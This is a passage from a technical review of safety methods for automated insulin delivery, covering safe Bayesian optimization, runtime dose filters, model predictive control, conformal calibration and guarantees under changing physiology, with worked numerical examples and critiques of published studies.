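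The same happens with commercial closed-loop systems. *Impact of Omnipod 5 automated insulin delivery on continuous glucose monitoring metrics* (2025) reports a median gain of 16 percentage points in time in range after people started the Omnipod 5. The share of users who met the goal of less than 4% of time below 70 mg/dL also rose, from 74% to 85%, although 61% of users had chosen the system's lowest glucose target, 110 mg/dL. *Long‐term use of Minimed™ 780G in children and adolescents* (2025) found more time in range and fewer lows with Medtronic's MiniMed 780G, and the improvements lasted 24 months.

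Once a person is already using such a system, lowering the glucose target brings the conflict back. *Real-world efficacy of MiniMed™780G recommended settings* (2025) summarizes an earlier analysis of 12,870 users, including 3,211 children under 15. Among children whose system assumed that a bolus stays active for two hours, the results were:

| Glucose target | Time in range | Time below 70 mg/dL |
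|---|---|---|
| 110 mg/dL | 76.5% | 2.7% |
| 100 mg/dL | 78.9% | 3.6% |

The lower target goes with 35 more minutes a day in range, 13 more below 70, and about 48 fewer above 180. That is a little under four fewer minutes of high glucose for each extra minute of low glucose. The higher target would score better under a reward that weights time below range ten times as heavily as time above it, but the lower target would score better if the two were weighted equally. A constraint that forbids any increase in time below 70 would rule out the lower target, and on these figures a child would then spend 35 fewer minutes a day in range.

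These were different children with different settings, so the target may not explain the whole difference. Doctors may have given the lower target mainly to children who rarely had lows. In that case, lowering it for everyone would add more than 13 minutes.

Shortening the time for which the system assumes a bolus stays active seems to offer a better trade-off. In another analysis of the same data, this increased time in range without affecting time below 70 mg/dL, so a constraint on low glucose would reduce that gain only slightly.

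People also choose different points on this trade-off. *Real-World Clinical Impact of Using Personal Glucose Targets* covers 8,604 users of a closed-loop system with adjustable targets. Adults aged 23 to 65 had a target between 120 and 139 mg/dL on 17% of days, compared with 33% for children aged 2 to 6.

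## Can a system try out doses on a patient safely?

The batch method's safety test protects a patient from a harmful new policy, but not from harm during the months of data gathering that come first, when only the clinician-set range limits the harm from random daily settings. With the CR range of 8.5 to 11 that Thomas and colleagues used, about 36 of 180 days would have a CR below 9, and values near 8.5 gave their main virtual patient frequent lows. The failure probability δ doesn't include these lows because they happen before the algorithm returns anything.

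A doctor can reduce this exposure by choosing a narrower range. A range starting at 9.5 would have spared this patient the worst days, but the doctor would have had to know that the smaller values were dangerous. It would also have prevented the algorithm from recommending anything below 9.5.

Another approach is to change the settings in small steps and measure the effect. Kashani, Tavasoli and Shakeri (2026), in *Data-Driven Personalization of Automated Insulin Delivery*, do this with two settings of a closed-loop controller. One scales the background insulin, and the other sets how strongly the controller guards against stacking insulin doses. The software varies both settings slightly from day to day, then moves them in the direction it estimates will lower a daily risk score. On 100 virtual adults with varying meals and insulin sensitivity, time in range after 17 weeks was 71.2%, compared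 with 67.5% without adaptation, and time below 70 mg/dL was practically the same.

The comparison was less favorable when the method took over from an existing one that scales total insulin. Time in range rose from 67.7% to 70.9%, but time below 70 also rose, from 0.99% to 1.34%, or about five more minutes a day. Kashani and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the settings end up close to the best ones, but they don't prove a limit on the chance that a setting tried along the way causes harm.

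### Safe Bayesian optimization

Bayesian optimization looks for the best input to an unknown process in as few trials as possible. It fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses the model to choose the next trial. Safe Bayesian optimization adds a rule about which trials it may choose from. Krishnamoorthy and Doyle (2022), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization using Interior-Point Methods*, apply it to the insulin dose for a meal:

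1. Start with a dose believed to be safe, such as a very small one.
2. After the meal, compute a penalty for overall glucose control and record the lowest glucose after the peak.
3. Model each of these two numbers as a function of the dose.
4. Rule out every dose for which a pessimistic estimate of the lowest glucose is below 70 mg/dL.
5. Give the most useful of the remaining doses with the next meal, and go back to step 2.

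The model is a Gaussian process, which gives an estimate μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every dose x. The standard deviation is small near doses the patient has already taken and grows with distance from them. How quickly it grows depends on the kernel, a function that specifies how closely the results of two doses are related.

A dose is allowed if

μ(x) − b σ(x) ≥ 70

where the multiplier b is

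b = B + v √( 2 (I + 1 + ln(1/δ)) )

B limits how large and how wiggly the true curve can be, as measured by the kernel (technically, it bounds the curve's RKHS norm). The noise level is v, and I is the most information the trials so far could have provided about the curve. If the assumptions hold, the true curve stays within b standard deviations of the estimate at every dose and after every meal, with probability at least 1 − δ. One δ therefore covers the whole series of trials, whereas with repeated Seldonian updates it has to be divided among the updates.

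### One step with numbers

Suppose a patient takes 0.5 units with a meal and glucose never falls below 150 mg/dL. Before this meal, the model's estimate of the lowest glucose was 70 at every dose, with a standard deviation of 60. The kernel's length scale is 5 units, which makes doses one unit apart closely related and doses 15 units apart almost unrelated. The noise has a standard deviation of 5 mg/dL, and b is set to 2 for simplicity. For two possible next doses, the model then gives:

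| Next dose | Estimate | Standard deviation | Pessimistic estimate | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units | 140 | 29 | 83 | yes |
| 5 units | 123 | 45 | 33 | no |

The largest allowed dose is about 3.5 units. The estimate for 5 units is well above the limit, but too uncertain.

Now the patient takes 3 units, and the lowest glucose is 125. With both meals in the model, the estimate for 5 units drops from 123 to 101, which makes that dose look riskier on average. But the standard deviation shrinks from 45 to 16, so the pessimistic estimate rises from 33 to about 70, and 5 units is now right at the limit.

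Calculating b from the formula would limit doses much more strictly. If we measure glucose in multiples of the noise, v is 1 and I is about 2.5. With δ = 0.05 and a smoothness bound of 1.5, b after the first meal is then about 5.1 instead of 2, and the largest allowed second dose would be 1.7 units instead of 3.5.

Step 5 also needs a definition of "most useful". Krishnamoorthy and Doyle use an optimistic estimate of the penalty, so a dose can be worth trying because it looks good or because little is known about it. To keep the choice inside the safe region, they subtract τ × ln(margin) from this estimate, where the margin is the distance between the pessimistic glucose estimate and 70, and pick the dose with the lowest result. As the margin shrinks to zero, the result grows to infinity. Interior-point methods in mathematics stay within their limits the same way.

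With their τ of 0.1, a margin of 13 mg/dL changes the score by −0.26, and a margin of 0.01 mg/dL changes it by +0.46. The term therefore does little to discourage doses just inside the limit.

### The two insulin studies of 2022

Krishnamoorthy and Doyle tested the method on ten adults in the UVA/Padova simulator. Every meal had 80 g of carbohydrate, the first dose was 0.5 units, and the algorithm could choose any dose from 0 to 20 units. It observed glucose for six hours after each meal, with the basal rate held constant. It had 15 meals to find the best dose and found it within five for all ten patients. Some sensor readings fell below 70 solely because of noise, but the simulated blood glucose never did.

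Krishnamoorthy and Doyle compared their method, on one simulated patient, with one that multiplies how promising each dose looks by the estimated probability that it is safe. That method can choose a dose that is probably unsafe if it looks promising enough. It tried doses so large that they say a real patient would have died, whereas theirs settled at about 6 units. Another method also used a logarithm to stay within the limit, but applied it to the model's best estimate instead of the pessimistic one, and caused a severe low in blood sugar at the second trial. A later extension of SafeOpt, a safe method from 2015, performed much like theirs.

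These results are encouraging, but identical meals make the problem far easier. Also, none of the ten patients had a low, but even if they were a random sample, as many as 26% of patients could still have one (the 95% upper confidence limit).

The starting dose was safe only in that it avoided lows. If someone needs 6 units and gets 0.5, and each unit lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL, their glucose ends up about 220 mg/dL higher than it would with the full dose. The basal insulin continues, and the dose rises within a few meals, so this is a smaller problem than six months on poor settings. It would matter more if the algorithm increased the dose slowly.

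*Personalized Dose Guidance using Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Krishnamoorthy and Doyle, 2022) used a more realistic test. The same ten virtual adults ate three meals a day, of randomly varying size, for three weeks. The model accounted for meal size and glucose at the start of the meal, so the allowed doses differed from meal to meal. When no dose met the safety rule, the algorithm went back to the safe starting dose.

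Five mild lows occurred in about 630 meals, three in one patient and two in another, and glucose never fell below 54 mg/dL. That is under 1% of meals, but two of the ten patients. Krishnamoorthy and Doyle also mention successful tests on 50 patients in a different simulator but don't give the results.

Neither study gives the value of b used in its insulin simulations, so it is unclear how these lows relate to the guarantee. The main text of the dose-guidance study defines the safe region by subtracting one standard deviation, but the theorem and pseudocode use b. If errors were normally distributed, the true value would be more than one standard deviation below the estimate 16% of the time.

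### Where the bound comes from

In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when b is wrong. They generated an artificial curve, so they knew its smoothness bound exactly, and ran SafeOpt on it 10,000 times for each choice of b.

| How they set b | Runs with an unsafe trial |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| From a formula, with a smoothness bound of a quarter of the true value | 1,338 |
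| From the same formula, with the true smoothness bound | 0 |

The formula used a δ of 0.01, which allows about 100 failures in 10,000 runs. The guarantee held easily when the smoothness bound was right and failed badly when the bound was too small. These failure rates don't apply to insulin, because the curve was probably much wigglier than a real dose response. But the fixed value of 2 was in line with earlier practice. Fiedler and colleagues found values of 2, 3 and 4 in published work, and to their knowledge every earlier implementation of SafeOpt had used such a rule of thumb.

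Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive the right smoothness bound, B, from practical knowledge. A doctor may know roughly how much glucose falls per unit of insulin, but that doesn't translate into a value for B. If B is set very high to be safe, the pessimistic estimates rule out every new dose. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) also concludes that nobody can currently ensure these methods are safe in practice while their safety depends on this bound.

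Some newer methods estimate the smoothness bound from the data instead of requiring it in advance. *PACSBO* (2024) introduces one such method, and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) adds a proof of safety for an algorithm that estimates the bound. However, the estimate has to come from a few trials at cautious doses, and a curve that is flat at those doses may drop steeply beyond them.

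Fiedler and colleagues propose a simpler rule for safety and use the Gaussian process only to decide which safe dose to try. If a trial at dose x gave a lowest glucose of y, a new dose x′ is allowed when

y − E − L × |x′ − x| ≥ 70

L is the most that one unit can change the lowest glucose, and E is the largest possible noise. After the meal with 3 units and a low point of 125, an L of 20 and an E of 20 would allow up to 4.75 units. This guarantee holds with certainty if L and E are correct. A doctor can at least discuss both numbers, since L is closely related to CF. But E has to cover the worst possible meal. If a long walk can shift the low point by 60 mg/dL, the result of the 3-unit meal doesn't justify any increase.

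### Real meals

All these rules limit the typical low point for a dose and treat the variation from meal to meal as noise. That made sense in the first insulin study, where the sensor readings fell below 70 but the actual glucose did not. In a real patient, much of that variation is real change in glucose. A dose with a typical low point of 72 mg/dL satisfies a limit of 70, but if meals vary around that point with a standard deviation of 15, glucose will fall below 70 after nearly 45% of them.

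The prediction errors in *Safe Data-Driven Insulin Dosage Decision Based on Physiology-Constrained Gaussian Process Learning* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) give an idea of how large this variation is. The patients were in hospital and ate similar meals at similar times, yet for those with type 2 diabetes, predictions of glucose after meals were off by 34 mg/dL on average. If the lowest glucose after a meal were equally hard to predict, with normally distributed errors, the predicted low for a dose would have to be about 140 mg/dL to keep glucose above 70 after 95% of meals. Glucose would probably be even harder to predict for someone at home, with snacks and exercise.

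Meals also overlap. Someone who eats at eight and again at one takes a second dose before the six hours are up, so the lowest glucose may result from both doses.

The kernel can also be wrong. Nothing in an ordinary Gaussian process makes predicted glucose fall as insulin increases. Cai and colleagues tested whether an unconstrained model predicted lower glucose with more insulin and higher glucose with more carbohydrate. It did so in only 67.8% of cases for type 1 diabetes and 59.4% for type 2. A safety rule based on such a model could approve a larger dose because the model predicts that the dose will *raise* glucose. Cai and colleagues built the correct directions into the model, which brought both figures to nearly 100%.

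One dosing method penalizes predicted low blood glucose and limits how much a dose can differ from the previous one, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on the probability of failure. In ten virtual adults, it increased time in the target glucose range from 85.9% with a standard bolus calculator to 90.1%, with almost no lows under either. Researchers also ran it on the records of 95 hospital patients without giving anyone the doses. Its mealtime doses were within 20% of the clinicians' in 65% of cases for type 1 diabetes and 73% for type 2. Agreement with clinicians is a useful check, but it doesn't show what would have happened if patients had received the doses that differed.

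### Model assumptions or more days

Safe Bayesian optimization needed less than two days' worth of meals, while the batch method needs months. This is partly because the task was easier, since it involved finding one dose for one repeated meal. The rest of the difference comes from the kernel, which lets a result at 3 units count as evidence about 4 and 5. The batch method makes no assumption about how glucose depends on the settings, so it needs enough days of data on each candidate range separately.

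The batch method makes two doubtful assumptions, that days are independent and that averages over them are close to normally distributed. More data usually makes the second more accurate. In safe Bayesian optimization, if the kernel or the smoothness bound is wrong, the first sign may be an episode of low blood glucose. Both methods also assume that the patient's response to insulin stays the same during data collection, which is more plausible over five meals than over six months.

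A doctor could combine the two by starting the batch method with a narrow range around the current settings and widening it towards values that look safe. This would reduce the number of bad days during data gathering. But each day's result would influence which settings the patient gets later, so Algorithm 12's t-test, which assumes independent draws from one fixed range, would no longer apply without changes.

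## Can each dose be checked before it is delivered?

A runtime filter is a separate program that passes, reduces or blocks each dose a policy proposes, just before the pump would deliver it. The filter needs only the proposed dose and the patient's recent readings, so it works with any policy, including a neural network that no doctor can inspect.

A filter can guarantee that a single dose is unlikely to push glucose below a limit in the next few hours. A Seldonian guarantee covers average harm under a policy over many days. Neither guarantee implies the other. A policy that causes few lows on average can still produce a dangerous dose when someone miscounts a meal, and a filter may catch that dose. But if the CR is slightly too small, every meal dose may pass the filter even though the patient has more lows over the year.

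### Caps on insulin

The simplest filter is a maximum dose. In *Zone-MPC Automated Insulin Delivery Algorithm Tuned for Pregnancy*, the controller may deliver at most four times the background rate during the day. A simulated adult who uses 43 units a day, about half of it as background insulin, has a background rate of roughly 0.86 units an hour, so the limit would be 3.4 units an hour.

Many permitted doses can still add up to an overdose, so the same controller also limits insulin on board:

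required insulin = (glucose − target) / CF

largest extra dose = required insulin − insulin on board, but never below 0

The extra dose is added to the background rate. In the earlier stacking example, the bolus formula gave another 9 units 90 minutes after a dose of 11.8 units. If 7 of the 11.8 units are still active, the cap allows only 2 more units.

A limit on active insulin can be too strict after a meal, because some of that insulin is there to cover food that hasn't reached the blood yet. In *Dynamic Rule-Based Algorithm to Tune Insulin-on-Board Constraints for a Hybrid Artificial Pancreas* (2020), Bertachi, Biagi and colleagues therefore use different limits for fasting and for the hours after a meal. Villa-Tamayo, García-Jaramillo and colleagues argue in *Interval Safety Layer Coupled With an Impulsive MPC for Artificial Pancreas* (2022) that the limit also has to adapt because a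 person's response to insulin keeps changing.

*GlucOS* (Venugopalan, Vijayanand et al., 2024) instead caps the difference between two controllers' insulin totals. A neural network anticipates meals and delivers insulin early, while a simple PID controller responds only to recorded sensor and pump data. Every five minutes, the software calculates how much more insulin the network has delivered over the past three hours than the PID controller would have. If the excess is greater than three hours' worth of background insulin, the software reduces the network's dose. The reasoning is that all correct controllers deliver about the same total over a long enough period and differ mainly in timing.

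For the average simulated adult, three hours of background insulin is about 2.6 units, enough to lower glucose by roughly 100 mg/dL at a correction factor of 40 mg/dL per unit. If the predicted meal never comes, glucose from the liver gradually offsets the extra insulin. But insulin peaks after one to two hours, before the liver has released three hours' worth of glucose, and Venugopalan and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong prediction might cause low blood glucose.

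### Stopping the pump before a low

A threshold-suspend pump stops background insulin for up to two hours when the sensor detects low glucose and the user doesn't respond to the alarm. This makes the episode less severe but comes too late to prevent it.

Predictive suspension acts earlier. *The Advanced Diabetes Technologies for Reduction of the Frequency of Hypoglycemia* describes how Medtronic's MiniMed 640G stops insulin when glucose is less than 70 mg/dL above the user's low limit and is forecast to be within 20 mg/dL of that limit in 30 minutes. If the limit is 60 mg/dL and glucose is 120 and falling by 1.5 mg/dL a minute, the forecast is 75, so the pump stops insulin.

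This kind of filter has been well tested in people. The review *Utility and precision evidence of technology* found 11 studies of threshold and predictive suspension, ten of them randomized, with 1,130 participants. *Predicting Factors Associated with Hypoglycemia Reduction with Automated Predictive Insulin Suspension* reports that in the SMILE trial of the 640G, adults who started with the most lows below 54 mg/dL had the largest reductions. Part of that may be chance, since people who enter a study during an unusually bad spell tend to improve anyway.

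The main drawback is false alarms, which make the pump withhold insulin the person needs. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* reports only mild rebound high blood sugar and minimal ketones after temporary suspensions.

### Model predictive control

Model predictive control (MPC) builds the check into the choice of dose. In *Model Predictive Control (MPC) of an Artificial Pancreas with Data-Driven Learning* (2023), the controller looks two hours ahead in eight steps and chooses the doses that minimize

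Σ [ q × (predicted glucose − target)² + r × (dose − background dose)² ]

while keeping predicted glucose and every dose within fixed limits. The weights are q = 1 and r = 10, and the target is 110 mg/dL by day and 125 at night, to reduce overnight lows. The pump delivers only the first of the eight doses. At the next step the controller takes a new reading and plans again, so it can correct a bad forecast before acting on the rest of the plan.

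The limits apply to predicted glucose, which may be wrong, so robust model predictive control (MPC) tightens them by the size of the possible error. *CHoKI-based MPC for blood glucose regulation in Artificial Pancreas* (2024) aims for 70 to 180 mg/dL and sets hard limits at 55 and 300. If a forecast could be 20 mg/dL too high, the controller would have to keep predicted glucose above 75 to keep actual glucose above 55. However, the study tightens the limits by the 90th percentile of past errors instead of the largest, on the grounds that extreme errors are very unlikely. This allows a wider range of doses but gives up the worst-case guarantee.

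*Glycemic Safety Tube* (Singh, Basu and colleagues, 2026) proves a worst-case guarantee for a simpler controller that doesn't optimize anything. Glucose stays within the chosen range as long as meals and the patient's physiology stay within known bounds and several conditions hold. One condition is that at the lower edge of the range, where the controller has already set insulin delivery to zero, the body's own tendency to raise glucose must outweigh the effect of the insulin still acting. With the study's average parameters, if a person's glucose settles at 110 mg/dL on background insulin, their body raises it by about 1.1 mg/dL a minute when it is at 70 mg/dL, so the remaining insulin must be lowering it more slowly than that.

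The proof has two weak points. It assumes insulin enters the blood immediately, but insulin from a real pump must first be absorbed from under the skin. It also assumes estimation errors never exceed three standard deviations. If errors are normally distributed, about one reading in 370 will exceed that limit, or about one every 31 hours with a reading every five minutes.

Chance-constrained MPC allows a small probability of error openly:

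Pr(glucose ≥ 70) ≥ 1 − α

If forecast errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15 mg/dL and α is 0.05, predicted glucose must be at least 95 mg/dL. The 5% applies to each check, and a controller that doses every five minutes makes 288 checks a day. A simple way to limit the chance of any error over the whole day to 5% is to divide α by 288, which raises the required forecast to about 124 mg/dL. This is stricter than necessary because neighboring forecasts tend to be wrong together. A controller with this rule would withhold insulin at healthy glucose levels.

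*Automated Synthesis of Safe Digital Controllers for Sampled-Data Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (2019) searches for PID controllers that keep a simulated patient's glucose between 72 and 288 mg/dL for a full 24 hours with probability at least 95%. That still allows glucose to leave the range on about 18 days a year, and the result depends on the simulated meals being realistic.

### A neural forecast with a safety margin

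Liu, Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation*, put a learned forecaster between a learned policy and the pump. Every three minutes, the policy proposes a dose of up to 3 units. A neural network then forecasts glucose over the next 30 minutes, assuming the patient gets that dose, and the filter computes two numbers from the forecast:

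W = w₁μ₁ + w₂μ₂ + … + w_Kμ_K

S = (μ_K − current glucose) / (K × Δt)

Here μₖ is predicted glucose at step k, K is the number of steps and Δt the time between them. W is a weighted average level, in which earlier predictions count more. S is the average slope. A dose passes if

Pr(W ≥ L and S ≥ −γ) ≥ 1 − α

where L is the lowest acceptable level and γ the fastest acceptable fall.

Suppose glucose is 130 mg/dL and the forecast is 115, 95 and 75 after 10, 20 and 30 minutes, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Then W is 101 mg/dL and S is −1.8 mg/dL per minute. If L were 80 and γ were 1.5, the forecast would pass the level check, because the final value of 75 has little weight, but it would fail the slope check.

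When a dose fails, the filter searches for the largest lower dose that passes by repeatedly halving the interval. If 2 units fail, it tries 1. If 1 passes, it tries 1.5, and so on. If it finds no safe dose, it delivers no insulin. This search assumes that more insulin always lowers the glucose forecast. Neural networks don't guarantee this, and neither did the unconstrained models of Cai and colleagues.

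The forecast also covers only 30 minutes, so it ends before the dose has had most of its effect. Liu and colleagues add fixed rules as a backup, including a cap on insulin on board and a limit late at night.

When glucose is high and rising, the filter skips the forecast check so that a cautious forecast cannot block insulin when the patient needs it most. But this is also when the policy is likely to propose its largest doses, and without the probability condition, only the fixed rules remain to prevent stacking.

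### What conformal calibration guarantees

Liu and colleagues use conformal prediction, which turns past forecast errors into a safety margin. Suppose the software has recorded how much too high each of 99 earlier forecasts was. It sorts these errors from smallest to largest and subtracts the 95th from the next forecast. If that error is 22 mg/dL, a forecast of 100 mg/dL becomes 78.

If the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, the chance that it is larger than the 95th of the old errors is 5%, so glucose will be at least 78 with 95% probability. With n past errors, the software uses the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This works for any distribution of errors and any forecaster, though a poor forecaster gets a larger margin.

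The 95% is an average over all situations. Suppose the bound holds for 99% of forecasts during quiet periods, which make up nine-tenths of the day, and for only 60% after meals. The overall rate is still about 95%.

Every place in the ranking is equally likely only if the errors are exchangeable, which means that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. Glucose data violate this condition. Two 30-minute forecasts made three minutes apart share nine of their ten readings, and a sensor that reads too high all afternoon produces a long run of errors in the same direction. As *Attention-Based Feature Online Conformal Prediction for Time Series* (2025) explains, the margins can then be too small to provide the promised coverage or too large to be useful.

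*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues, 2025) derives guarantees that hold when errors are weakly dependent, and reviews ways to handle stronger dependence. Some methods give more weight to relevant past errors, and others keep updating the errors or the target coverage. *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) also covers methods that treat a whole trajectory as one unit. For insulin, that unit could be a day, and a 95% bound would then need at least 19 days of data. Updating the margin after each error suits many forecasting problems, but in insulin dosing the margin would grow only after the patient's glucose had fallen lower than predicted.

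The past errors come from doses that an earlier policy chose, and the forecaster may be much worse at predicting the effects of the doses a new policy prefers. Searching for the largest safe dose makes this worse, because it favors doses whose forecasts happen to be too optimistic. If the filter blocks a dose, nobody finds out whether its forecast was right. As with the hospital records, more data of the same kind won't fix this.

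Liu and colleagues don't report α or check how often the bound held. They also don't explain how they combined the margins for level and slope, although the condition requires both to hold at once.

Their results suggest that the filter let through too much insulin. After 30 days of training, they ran each virtual adult for 14 days with the same four meals every day. Time in range averaged 83.75% in the results, although the abstract gives 87.9%. Glucose was below 70 mg/dL for 8.83% of the time, which is over two hours a day and more than twice the usual 4% limit. A PID controller did much worse, with 21.76% of the time below 70, but five hours of lows a day suggests it was badly tuned. The study has no run with the filter switched off, so the improvement over the PID controller may come from the learned policy.

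### Two safety layers for reinforcement learning

*A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* compares a learned policy with and without a predictive limiter. The limiter simulates 30 sequences of doses over the next 30 minutes and rejects any that is predicted to cause low blood glucose. It then gives the first dose of the best remaining sequence. If none remains, a fixed formula adjusts the policy's dose.

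The study simulated ten adults and ten children for 100 days each. Meal times varied by up to 15 minutes and carbohydrate amounts by up to 10%. Unlike the learned policy, the standard basal–bolus treatment used for comparison received the carbohydrate content of each meal in advance.

| Group and treatment | Time in range | Time below 70 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|
| Adults, policy alone | 69.97% | 1.43% |
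| Adults, policy with limiter | 72.51% | 1.62% |
| Adults, standard treatment | 69.85% | 0.95% |
| Children, policy alone | 53.17% | 3.51% |
| Children, policy with limiter | 55.21% | 3.21% |
| Children, standard treatment | 66.47% | 7.95% |

For adults, the limiter added 37 minutes a day in range and almost three minutes below 70, so its benefit was better control of high glucose. This benefit is uncertain because the published percentages of time for adults with the limiter add up to only 98%, and the missing 2 points are nearly as large as the gain in time in range. The children spent much less time in range than under standard treatment, but also less than half as much time below 70.

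The small increase in adult lows may be due to the threshold for a predicted low, which the study gives as 70 mg/dL in one place and 54 in others. A threshold of 54 would let mild lows through. The comparison also doesn't isolate the limiter's effect, because the policy learned from the doses the limiter chose. The limiter started working only once the forecaster's typical error had fallen below 15 mg/dL, so it offered no protection in early training, when the policy was at its worst.

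The study reports that, in a test with random snacks on one adult, the limiter reduced time *below* range from 26.17% to 20.56%. These figures are probably for time above range, because otherwise the patient would have had five hours of lows a day and almost no highs.

Zhao, Chaw and colleagues (2025), in *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning*, combine a reward that penalizes lows with a module that multiplies every proposed dose by

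(glucose / 112.5) × (glucose / previous glucose)²

The module reduces doses further at night and stops insulin below 80 mg/dL. In a ten-day test on all 30 simglucose patients, meal sizes varied by up to 20% and meal times by up to 30 minutes, and the controller received no information about meals. Median time in range was 87.45%, median time below 70 mg/dL was 0.75%, and no patient spent more than 2% of the time below 70. A PID controller that received meal information had medians of 76.53% in range and 2.87% below 70.

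These are very good results, but Zhao and colleagues didn't test the policy without the module. The module can also raise a dose, so it isn't purely a filter. If glucose has fallen from 205 to 200 in three minutes, the formula multiplies the dose by 1.7, even though glucose falling at that rate would reach 100 within an hour. The formula also doesn't account for insulin already active. In the tests this did little harm, perhaps because no dose exceeded 0.52 units. When every simulated sequence leads to a predicted low, the limiter in the 2026 study falls back on nearly the same formula, so it too can increase a dose.

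### Where filters fail

A filter that only reduces doses can do little once the pump has delivered too much insulin. For the average simulated adult, suspending delivery for two hours withholds about 1.7 units, which offsets a glucose drop of roughly 70 mg/dL at a correction factor of 40 mg/dL per unit. A meal dose that is 3 units too large lowers glucose by an extra 120 mg/dL. Even if the pump stops right after the meal, the filter can't make up the difference, and the person has to eat. The filter therefore has to catch a large bolus before delivery, when the forecast depends on the same carbohydrate estimate that made the bolus too large.

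The policy and the filter can also be wrong together. If the sensor reads 180 when glucose is 110, the policy proposes too much insulin and the filter's forecast makes that dose look safe. The 2026 limiter also trains its forecaster on data the policy generated, so the same situations are missing from the training of both. The simple controller in GlucOS doesn't learn from such data, but it relies on the same sensor as the policy.

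Stricter limits reduce some of these errors but cause more highs. Rigid rules can also cause lows if they let the filter add insulin. Kwon and colleagues found that glucose control was often worse with a rule-based shield than with no shield. The shield corrected highs with large boluses, which caused lows, and then recommended food, so glucose swung up and down. A shield that used forecasts did better in most of their tests on unseen patients.

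A good filter should rarely fail, so its failure rate is hard to estimate with ordinary simulations. *In-silico Risk Analysis of Personalized Artificial Pancreas Controllers via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) uses importance sampling to simulate dangerous combinations of behavior and physiology more often, then reweights the results to correct for this oversampling. With the same number of runs, this produced 2 to 10 times as many episodes of low blood glucose and cut the variance of the estimated risk by a factor of 2 to 4.

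A filter and a Seldonian safety test can work together. The filter could block the worst doses during the months of random settings, when the test offers no protection yet. As long as the filter's rules stay the same, the reweighting of past days remains valid, because the probability of drawing each CR and CF is still known. The test measures the harm from the settings and the filter together, so if the manufacturer later loosens the filter, data from the old days no longer show how the patient would do under the looser rules.

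## Does the guarantee survive a change of body, sensor or patient?

The batch method assumes that a patient's days are independent draws from one distribution and that future days will come from the same distribution. Neither assumption holds for real patients, and when the second fails, a record from the winter can be a poor guide to the summer.

An infection usually raises a person's insulin needs for days. Exercise lowers glucose and can keep lowering it for hours afterwards. Some women need more insulin in the days before a period. Growth changes insulin needs slowly but by a large amount. Kwon and colleagues simulate children averaging 36 kg and adolescents averaging 48 kg. For type 1 diabetes, they set background insulin in proportion to weight, so growing from 36 to 48 kg would raise it by a third. If the total daily dose rose by as much, the 1,700 rule would lower CF by a quarter.

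People also change their behavior in response to treatment. Someone who has had several lows at night may start eating before bed, which prevents lows that the settings would otherwise cause. The settings then look safer than they are, and the lows return when the person stops snacking.

### Days that affect each other

If a bad day makes the next one more likely to be bad, 180 days contain less information than the t-test assumes. In the earlier case with 27 candidate ranges, if penalties on neighboring days had a correlation of 0.3 that faded as days got further apart, the old policy's margin would need to be 36% larger. A candidate's margin would need to be only about 10% larger, because the software draws settings at random every morning, which scatters the candidate's 45 days through the record. If the algorithm ignored the correlation, the limit on the chance that any of its 28 bounds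 is wrong would rise from 5% to about 12%.

The software counts lows after midnight under the next day's settings, which causes a different error. Suppose a third of the lows from a given range come after midnight. Because the software draws the next day's settings at random, the record then shows only two-thirds of the true difference between the candidate and the old policy. A harmful range still looks harmful, but less so, and a good one is less likely to pass the test. Counting each day from breakfast to breakfast would avoid most of this error.

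### A body that changes

The random daily draws also help when the body changes during data collection. If a patient has several colds one winter, they affect all the candidates about equally, so the comparison is fair for that winter, but the result may not hold afterwards.

Suppose someone needs a CR of 8.5 in winter and 10 in spring, after taking up cycling. A test on the winter record could correctly approve a range around 8.5. In spring, using a CR of 8.5 would give 7.1 units instead of 6 for a meal with 60 g of carbohydrate. With a CF of 40, the extra insulin would lower glucose by about 42 mg/dL.

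Using only recent days makes the record more relevant but much smaller. With 60 days instead of 180, only about 15 would fall inside each candidate range. In the earlier example, a candidate would have to reduce the low-glucose penalty by about 86% to pass, compared with 45% for the full record.

### Forecasting instead of averaging

Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, extended the Seldonian approach to conditions that change smoothly. Their method, SPIN, aims to ensure that a new policy will do at least as well as a known safe one on a *future* day:

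Pr(V(new, k + h) ≥ V(safe, k + h)) ≥ 1 − δ

V is a policy's expected score on a given day, k is the last recorded day, and h is the number of days ahead. Like Algorithm 11, SPIN keeps separate days for the search and the safety test. The test has five steps:

1. For each past day, use importance sampling to estimate how the candidate would have scored.
2. Fit a smooth curve through these estimates.
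3. Extend the curve to the coming days.
4. Repeat this for the safe policy, then compute a lower bound on the candidate's forecast and an upper bound on the safe policy's, each with a failure probability of δ/2.
5. Use the candidate only if its lower bound is above the safe policy's upper bound. Otherwise, use the safe policy.

Suppose a candidate's average low-glucose penalty rises steadily from 0.10 in the first month to 0.30 in the sixth, while the safe policy's stays at 0.25. The candidate's six-month average is 0.20, so a test on averages would favor it. But if the trend continues, its penalty will be 0.34 in the seventh month, compared with 0.25 for the safe policy.

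For the curve, SPIN uses a weighted sum of a few sine and cosine waves:

score on day i = w₁φ₁(i) + w₂φ₂(i) + … + noise

Each φ is a fixed function of the day number, and least-squares regression finds the weights w. If the only φ were a constant, the curve would be a flat line, and SPIN would make the same assumption as the ordinary test.

### The wild bootstrap

A forecast needs a margin for chance, but the patient has only one record, so the wild bootstrap creates artificial records from it. For each day, the software takes the difference between the estimated score and the fitted curve and reverses its sign with probability one half. If a day's score was 0.05 above the curve, its artificial score is either 0.05 above or 0.05 below. The software then fits a new curve to the artificial scores and makes a new forecast.

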